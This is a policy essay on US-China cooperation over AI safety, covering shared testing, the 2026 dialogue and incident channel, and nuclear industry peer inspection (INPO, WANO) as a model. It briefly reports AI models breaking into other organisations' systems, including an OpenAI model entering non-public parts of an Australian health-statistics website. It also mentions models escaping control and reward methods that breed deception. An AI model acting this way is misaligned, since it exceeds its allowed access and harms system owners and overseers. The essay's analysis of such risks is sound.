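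### A test and a training method

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate training methods as an area of their own, but their four risks can help to assess one. Suppose that an American and a Chinese laboratory are considering two joint projects. One would develop a test of how often a model gives false answers. The other would develop a way to train models to follow instructions more reliably. Their risks might look like this:

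| Risk | Test for false answers | Method for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the frontier | Low. Developers might train models to score well, but more truthful models would be welcome | High. The method would make models more useful for almost any task |
| Helping the rival catch up | Low, if the test contains no techniques for improving performance | High, if the rival is behind and can use the method in its next model |
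| Revealing other secrets | Low, if the questions cover ordinary facts | Low for military secrets, but the laboratories might reveal commercially valuable data and training techniques |
| Creating opportunities for harm | Low, if each laboratory tests its own models | Moderate. A partner could tamper with shared code or data, and an obedient model also obeys people with harmful aims |

The laboratories could therefore share the test fairly easily but would probably hesitate to share the training method. This is awkward because the method could make the models safer, while the test would only show whether they needed improvement.

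Part of this result could reverse if the test instead measured how well a model could break into computer networks, because the laboratories would need to discuss real weaknesses in those networks. They would also want to know the most the model could do, and the techniques for finding this out can improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, but some developers later built it into their products. A test of a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants that ability measure their progress.

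Several American companies have tested each other's models, which requires some access to a competitor's system. Two governments could instead exchange only their testing methods and let each side test its own models, though neither could then be sure the other had reported its results honestly. They might also keep the exact questions private, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without being safe. Early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment without revealing the test data.

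The training method might also become easier to share if the laboratories separated its findings from the instructions for carrying it out. For example, one laboratory could warn the other that a common way of rewarding models makes them more likely to deceive users, without explaining the better way it had developed. The warning would be less useful than the full method, but the other laboratory would know which problem to look for.

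### Research that also makes AI more capable

The main objection to sharing AI safety research is that much of it, such as training through human feedback, also makes AI more capable and so helps the rival compete. *Safetywashing* (2024) shows that the label "safety" is unreliable. It compares models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities and finds that some of those scores rise closely with capability, so a developer can report progress on safety when it has only built a more powerful model. The paper recommends that anyone proposing a safety test report how strongly its scores correlate with general capability, and that researchers design tests for which the correlation is weak.

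One reply is that researchers can measure how much capability their safety work adds and choose projects that add little. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests checking whether a safety method also improves results on general tasks, such as recognizing images or playing video games. It cites the success of anomaly detection, which helps a system notice when something is unlike what it has seen before. Researchers have improved anomaly detection without substantially improving general performance. Rivals could run the same check before deciding whether to share a method.

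*Safetywashing* also points out that some safety problems disappear as models become more capable, while others get worse. This suggests a way to choose what to share. A government has little reason to help a rival with a problem that the rival's next model will solve anyway. Help would matter most with the problems that get worse, which ordinary progress is also less likely to solve.

But general tests cannot measure everything a rival might gain, because a safety method could make customers or generals willing to rely on a model without changing its scores. Bengio and colleagues say that worries about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, and that progress on these problems would help innovation as well as safety. A government that wants to slow its rival's adoption of AI might see that as a reason not to share such progress. Similarly, Kennedy had stopped sending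 nuclear weapons to NATO allies until he had a plan for PALs, so the locks made each weapon safer but also made it easier to station more of them abroad.

Another reply is that sharing is worthwhile even if the rival gains something. Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety because a crash can frighten passengers away from both companies. The comparison works best for commercial AI, where an accident could damage public confidence in the whole industry. It is less convincing for military AI, because an army that distrusts its rival has no reason to care whether the rival's soldiers trust their equipment.

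How much of a gain to tolerate depends on how bad it would be to lose. The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' race model give a rough idea. Suppose that two teams are equally likely to win and both have a safety level of 0.5. One of them has a method that would raise the other's safety to 0.6 but also improve its chance of winning. The table shows how far that chance could rise before sharing became a mistake, assuming that neither team otherwise changed its precautions:

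| Enmity of the team that shares | Highest acceptable chance that the rival wins |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 53% |
| 1 | 50%, so any gain for the rival is too much |

At an enmity of 0.4, a team could accept a large boost to its rival's capability in exchange for a modest improvement in safety. At 0.8, it could accept almost none. At 1, it would not benefit from sharing even a method that added no capability, because it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. This contradicts the claim that every state has an interest in its rivals' safety, but perhaps few governments are that hostile. Even at the height of the Cold War, American leaders much preferred Soviet weapons under firm control to a war that nobody had ordered.

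With AI, a company may often be the one to decide whether to share a safety technology. The American government controlled the design of its nuclear locks and could decide whom to tell. A developer that discovers a safety method can usually publish it for everyone, including competitors in China, without negotiating. If it published only the principle, each competitor would have to work out the details alone, much as the Soviet Union could with the early PALs. Publishing the principle alone would help least with methods that depend on close knowledge of a particular model. To share those, engineers from rival companies or countries would have to examine each other's systems, which would require the kind of trust that American officials did not have in China or Pakistan.

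## American and Chinese government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, the main result of an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed it warned that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together. They accepted no limits on what they could build and no means of checking each other's conduct, so signing committed them to little else. The summit's main achievement was probably China's presence, since some British politicians had opposed inviting it.

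Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American government sent specialists in technology and national security, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The most important of these were the export controls on advanced chips that the Commerce Department had introduced in October 2022. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and held no second round before Biden left office.

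Presidents Biden and Xi reached a clearer common position in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Security experts from both countries have since built on this principle in proposals for military AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Neither government gave anything up, since neither had wanted to hand such decisions to a machine, and outsiders could not tell whether they kept the promise. But both governments included it in their official accounts, so each can quote the other's words if it has doubts.

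Three months later the new Trump administration refused to sign the final statement of an AI summit in Paris, which the Chinese government did sign.

### How AI joined the trade talks

Official contacts on AI resumed in earnest when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with giving AI a more pragmatic place in the dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in Beijing that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety and could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's Stanford forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how promising the new channels were.

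Bessent's reasoning fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who knows it is far ahead can take more precautions without losing. But if the American government talks only because it is winning, it may lose interest as Chinese developers catch up, which is when the closely matched rivals would have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Further security breaches and whistleblowers' complaints kept AI in the news until Xi came to Washington in September, according to Al-Sayed (2026) in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The weekend before Xi arrived, American and Chinese economic negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China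 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Leaving AI to the trade negotiators was practical because they already met often, and the presidents, who had planned four meetings in 2026, wanted something to announce at each. But a quarrel over tariffs could also hurt cooperation on AI. The current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

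### One agreement in two versions

Xi's state visit ended on September 25, and each government published its own list of results. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drug traffickers and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The passages on AI are almost identical in the two lists, but they differ in a few places:

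| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subject of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Choice of name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The difference in names has continued. In November, Bessent spoke about a dialogue on "superintelligence", but China's state news agency reported it in English as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). This does little harm as long as both governments mean AI in general. But the White House had announced an agreement on a name for the technology, and the Chinese government did not follow it even in its own list of results. The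 two governments could disagree much more seriously about what they had agreed to report, since neither has defined an "incident".

According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system disrupted a military network, the two governments might then use either line, and the list does not specify how the lines would be coordinated.

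American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. The American government had also asked the G20 countries not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

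Chinese officials sounded much more enthusiastic. Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These statements are weak evidence that China would accept real limits, because praising a dialogue commits nobody to anything and the country that is behind has more to gain from talks that might slow the leader or loosen its export controls.

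### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

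The American side expects the testing exchange, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it. It is also unclear how much the American government could share. It only encourages companies to submit their models, according to Al-Sayed, so the developers probably hold much of the relevant experience.

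Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions. Bessent reported that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and on television the next day he described the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements.

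Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its terms are unclear in Bessent's account. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Some warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile because a sailor would react too slowly. Only the first rule would seem to forbid this. Without a text that both governments have published, neither could easily accuse the other of a breach.

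It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On November 17 EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced neither a date nor who would staff the channel. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a session. The Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, has moved faster. Its officials first met on November 13, by video, and its agriculture working group planned to meet for the first time soon afterwards, according to Ng. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the governments might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

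### Chips as an obstacle

AsiaOne reported that the chip restrictions the Commerce Department tightened just before the Shenzhen meeting also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

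The export controls make cooperation harder because they have been the main Chinese grievance since at least Geneva. A Chinese official who wanted to tell the Americans about a failure in a Chinese model would have to explain to colleagues why they should help a government that is trying to limit China's computing power. Bessent gave Chinese officials another reason for caution when he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks.

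Although export controls could make it harder for the United States and China to agree on restraint, they could also make it easier for the United States to show restraint alone. When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported. The larger the American lead, the longer American developers can slow down without that happening. But Trump has mostly talked about using the lead to win, and it only makes restraint easier if the United States uses it for caution.

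The export controls could also make an AI agreement harder to verify. Many proposals for verification rely on tracking chips, which is easier while a few firms in countries friendly to the United States make nearly all of them. If the controls help to create a large Chinese chip industry, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, and the American government could learn less from its export licences.

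Easing some chip export restrictions in exchange for cooperation on safety would require the American departments to agree. The Treasury has led the talks, but the Commerce Department writes the export rules. Bessent spoke of differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, then played them down in November. Only the president could settle such a dispute, and Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips.

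### What would happen after an accident

The channel would have to handle incidents such as an American company's AI model entering non-public parts of a Chinese ministry's website. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

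OpenAI would first have to notice what the model had done and then tell the American government. Al-Sayed notes that some recent hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them. A company might hesitate to report an incident if it knew its report could reach Beijing, where officials might blame the company publicly or pass technical details to its competitors.

American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to justify a call. A break-in at a statistics website might not count as a national security threat under the original American proposal. The Chinese ministry could disagree, especially if it found the intrusion before anyone called.

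Finally, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the American explanation was true. An intrusion by a runaway AI agent may leave much the same traces as one by a spy, and a spy agency that feared discovery could also claim that its intrusion was an accident. The warning would be most credible if it came before Chinese officials had found anything and included details they could check in their own records. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

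Al-Sayed considers a much worse accident, in which AI agents break into a rival's power grid or other critical infrastructure. Military and nuclear command systems may depend on some of the same networks, and American nuclear policy of 2022 suggests the United States might respond to some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. The experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn that each government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No company could finish an investigation in that time. The most useful first message might be only that the sending government had not ordered the attack and was trying to stop it.

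Al-Sayed examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, as a possible model for AI. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats, mostly notices that arms control agreements require. Agreeing on such formats for AI would force the two governments to settle practical questions, such as what a report must contain and who may send it. But while each government knows what its own missiles are doing, it may not know what the most advanced AI is doing, because companies build and run it. Al-Sayed therefore considers the model pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

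That judgement is too strong, since a company can report an accident without a legal duty to do so, as OpenAI did. But a channel that relied on voluntary reports would be least reliable when a company had the most to hide. The Chinese government could probably get information from its developers more easily, but it might still not give an honest warning. The Soviet government, for example, gave a false account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

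### What the two governments have agreed

By the end of November 2026, the agreements and announcements covered four of the five kinds of coordination, though some only barely:

| Kind of coordination | Agreed or announced | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings | A dialogue on risks and benefits | An agenda that both have published |
| Joint research | Nothing | Any shared project |
| Common tests and standards | An exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expects | A public Chinese commitment, and a standard for either side to meet |
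| Incident warnings | A channel between the governments | A threshold, known staff and a duty to warn |
| Restraint | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, human involvement in other military decisions | A published text on the other military decisions, verification, and any duty to slow development |

The missing reporting threshold is probably the easiest gap to fill. In 1971, the American and Soviet governments listed the nuclear incidents that each had to report to the other. A similar list for AI might include a model that escapes its developer's control, an intrusion into the other country's networks, and the theft of a dangerous model. A government would have good reason to report an intrusion, because silence could make it look guilty. It would be much less willing to report a theft, because the report would tell its rival that someone was offering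 a powerful model for sale. The list would therefore need to require reports in cases where self-interest was not enough to prompt them.

An agreement to share warnings depends less on verification than an agreement to restrain AI development. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to a pause, so they have avoided the harder problem of verifying one. In 2026, American companies announced a slowdown, but neither government did.

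The presidents' good relationship is also a weak basis for the talks. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump will leave office in January 2029, and the talks Biden and Xi started did not continue after the last change of president. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful after the September summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). That would require officials to keep meeting after the presidents lost interest.

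### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments already cooperate on testing, but China is not among them. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes, public bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 ten members launched an international network of such institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

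In a modest first joint exercise, several of the network's institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, false answers and performance in different languages. They wanted to find out why testers who examine the same model can get different results. This work is necessary because two governments cannot agree that a model is too dangerous to release if their tests produce different results about what it can do.

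In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflected a shift towards national security and, in the American case, towards helping industry. The institutes are also small compared with the companies they examine. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, Britain gave its institute £100 million for two years, less than the major companies spend in a week.

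Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it is a coalition of existing organisations, and it is unclear how far it can act for the Chinese government. Chinese membership of the network would also be awkward for both sides, because the other members are mostly American allies and partners, who may discuss tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons that they would not want Chinese officials to see.

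Chinese testers could repeat the network's first exercise with the Americans without China joining the network. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, and Chinese developers publish powerful models in the same way. Each country could test one American and one Chinese model, then compare results without giving the other access to its laboratories or secrets. This would be a practical first task for the exchange that Bessent described. The Commerce Department houses both the American testing centre and the officials who restrict chip exports, so it would have to cooperate with China on testing while limiting its access to chips.

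### Would a crisis have to come first?

Chatham House argues that lasting international rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them on its own, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential models and training methods. Both governments hope that AGI would give them an advantage no rival could match, and both fear losing the race.

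Governments also lack the means to enforce an agreement. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI law. The United Nations usually works by consensus, which tends to weaken whatever it adopts. Countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is, so they may not accept the same evidence of a breach.

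This argument is weakest on American incentives. American regulation cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, so a president who feared one would have a reason to accept some limits in exchange for Chinese limits, provided the United States could check that China kept to them. Verification methods that don't reveal the model could also reduce the Chinese objection once they are ready.

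Recent events support the rest of it fairly well. The two governments agreed on the channel two months after the July break-in, and the Cold War hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In both cases a frightening event led to better communication but did not limit the competition. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

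Waiting for something worse would be dangerous and might not produce agreement. A crisis can bring governments together only if they agree on what happened, and Chatham House itself raises the problem of disputed facts. If a Chinese bank failed after a cyberattack by an American model, Chinese leaders might see an act of war where American officials saw a software fault, and the incident could end cooperation altogether.

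The best case for modest channels is that officials who have already agreed on terms, contacts and message formats have some chance of establishing the facts before their leaders act. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even those.

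Officials could also practise through joint exercises, in which one side would report an invented accident and the other would ask questions and decide how to respond. Neither side would have to reveal a real weakness, and both would learn whether someone answers at night, whether that person understands the message, and how long it takes to get an explanation from the company responsible.

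## How nuclear power companies came to inspect one another

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. That December, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation through which they have inspected one another's plants ever since. A presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", but no law required it to. INPO's founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that some executives had already decided in April and May that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety.

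Before the Three Mile Island accident, the companies had little to do with each other. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how this changed. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that the book's title refers to the executives' new belief that a disaster at one plant would badly damage all of them. They had good reason to believe this, since the public reaction to the accident kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*. That chapter of the official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

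The companies may also have had a more direct financial reason. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, had in effect made them each other's insurers, and that they noticed this only after the accident.

### Visits, grades and insurance

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent staff, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for a single visit. When the Oil Spill Commission studied the system in about 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. The inspectors spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. They watched operators deal with problems in a simulator and avoided checklists so that plant staff would not merely tick boxes.

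INPO's members funded it according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget of $99 million let it match the industry's salaries and hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected, which government agencies often cannot afford to do. INPO now also monitors plants between visits and lets companies compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

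INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of plants received a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4.

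INPO also studies equipment failures and operators' mistakes, works out which of them could happen elsewhere, and warns the whole industry. When it posts lessons from an inspection on its private website, it removes the plant's name, so a company can admit a mistake without being identified.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, also charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its insurance. No company had tried to leave INPO by the time of the Oil Spill Commission's report.

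INPO has no legal authority over its members, whereas the NRC can fine a company or close a plant. NRC inspectors read INPO's reports but do not keep copies. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. To save money, a government could easily cut its AI inspections in the same way and rely on the companies' own inspectors.

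INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make companies defensive and their staff less candid. They also thought companies would then aim only to meet the legal requirements. Their arguments are reasonable, but secrecy leaves the public knowing less. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

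### Peach Bottom

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives responded by reviewing the organisation and giving it more authority, according to Wallace (2011). INPO then had to deal with the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and repeatedly failed to fix the problems inspectors found there.

Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the dispute in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board on January 11, 1988, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO's inspectors had reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave Peach Bottom a 5, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that its standards were "unacceptably low". INPO sent more letters and another team, and Pate met the company's leaders privately. The plant kept running throughout this period, and its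 grade improved only to a 4 after an inspection in October 1986.

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Witnesses later said that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights on duty, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep.

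The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter, written less than a year later, gives a different explanation. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they had seen, and went to the NRC when nothing improved.

INPO became much more forceful once the plant had closed. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August Pate told a committee of the company's directors that any improvements were unlikely to last, because the senior managers had not changed their approach. The next inspection produced another rating of 5. When INPO's team presented its findings to Everett in October, he asked why they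 were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners.

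Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. On February 16 another utility lent Philadelphia Electric its head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, to reorganise the nuclear department and prepare Peach Bottom to restart, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). Three weeks later the company announced that Everett would retire and McNeill would stay permanently, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The NRC approved the restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

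INPO could therefore help remove the leaders of a member company, but only after more than two years of warnings had failed and the regulator had closed the plant. The closure gave the directors a reason to listen to Pate, because they were paying for replacement power and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. Without the closure, Everett could probably have kept resisting. The Oil Spill Commission says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom had run for more than a year after receiving one. INPO had more influence after the case because the other chief executives had seen what happened to Everett and Austin.

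### Did the inspections make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. According to the Oil Spill Commission, they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and cut a collective measure of radiation incidents to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. They also became more reliable. From 2007 to 2014 the typical reactor could produce about 91 per cent of its maximum output, according to slides by James Ellis, a retired admiral who once led INPO.

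It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so there were no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC was also inspecting the plants, and companies had a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while shut. Rees considered the industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful. The Oil Spill Commission wrote more cautiously that INPO appeared to have helped. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour and had said it might not be impartial, since the industry pays for its work.

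The system failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 the plant's staff found that leaking coolant had severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, one of the barriers that keep radiation from escaping. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the agency itself had not adequately reviewed relevant operating experience.

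Spreading such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs. The regulator did not make up for the failure either, because it had let the company delay the shutdown during which the damage was found. Having both an industry inspectorate and a public regulator is safer than having only one of them only if they do not overlook the same things. Ellis himself described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

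### Across the Cold War blocs

American utilities had founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island, and the explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant in April 1986 led the rest of the world's nuclear operators to form a similar body. On May 15, 1989, three years after Chernobyl, representatives of nearly all 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, from 31 countries, gathered in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

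WANO adopted much of INPO's approach. Its members review each other's plants, share incident reports, and help each other with technical problems and training, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. It now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors, according to WANO's *Our History*.

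But WANO had much less power over its members than INPO did. INPO's members shared a national regulator and an insurer that looked at their grades, and their chief executives could all meet in one room. WANO's members answered to about 30 governments, and some members, including the Soviet operators, were part of the state. If a Soviet plant had ignored its reviewers as Everett did, WANO would have had no common regulator to inform and no shared insurer that could raise the plant's premiums. It had to rely mostly on persuasion and the operators' fear of another Chernobyl.

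WANO also worked more slowly. It conducted its 200th peer review in 2003, 14 years after its founding, at a plant in Ukraine (WANO, 2003). At the rate it was inspecting American sites in about 2010, INPO would have needed six years to complete 200 inspections.

Even so, operators on both sides of the Cold War had agreed to open their plants to one another while their governments still aimed nuclear missiles at each other. Visits to civilian power plants revealed few military secrets, and WANO's reviewers came to help the plant rather than catch it cheating.

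American and Chinese AI developers could start in a similar way, by sharing accident reports and inviting each other to observe how they respond to accidents. Visits to see how they train their models would be much harder to arrange.

### What AI companies lack

Ellis gave a lecture at Stanford about why INPO works and why it "can't be replicated", according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. Competition is one obvious difficulty. In the 1980s most Americans bought their electricity from whichever company served their area, so a utility could let in another utility's engineers without risking the loss of its customers. Electricity deregulation later brought more competition and pressure to cut costs, as the NRC noted, but by then INPO was well established. An AI company that admitted Anthropic's or OpenAI's engineers would show its methods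 to people who could use them to win its customers.

The utilities also had little reason to race each other. Teams in that position take full precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Rees found that the utilities' safety practices before Three Mile Island were appalling. The companies had grown complacent, and each managed its plants largely in isolation. Visits from experienced colleagues are a good remedy for complacency, and AI companies may be complacent too. But managers who knowingly take a risk to stay ahead of a rival already understand the danger, and INPO's success is little evidence that peer pressure would stop them.

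The Oil Spill Commission faced the same problem when it considered an INPO for oil companies, which also compete directly. It expected them to worry about antitrust law and exposing trade secrets. They also used more varied technology than nuclear plants, so an inspector from one company might know less about another's equipment. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* agreed that much of the model did not fit, but found the idea of an industry safety body intriguing. The Commission recommended adapting INPO so that permanent staff would carry out inspections alongside experts on loan, and confidential information would be protected. An AI version could similarly let rivals' employees examine only release tests, security and incident handling, not training methods.

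The Commission insisted that such a body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the oil industry's safety standards and lobbied for the industry. An industry representative had told the Commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that nearly every company could already reach. The standards body that the leading AI companies are planning, which is modelled on a financial self-regulator, would also be tempted to set low standards if it lobbied for those companies in Washington.

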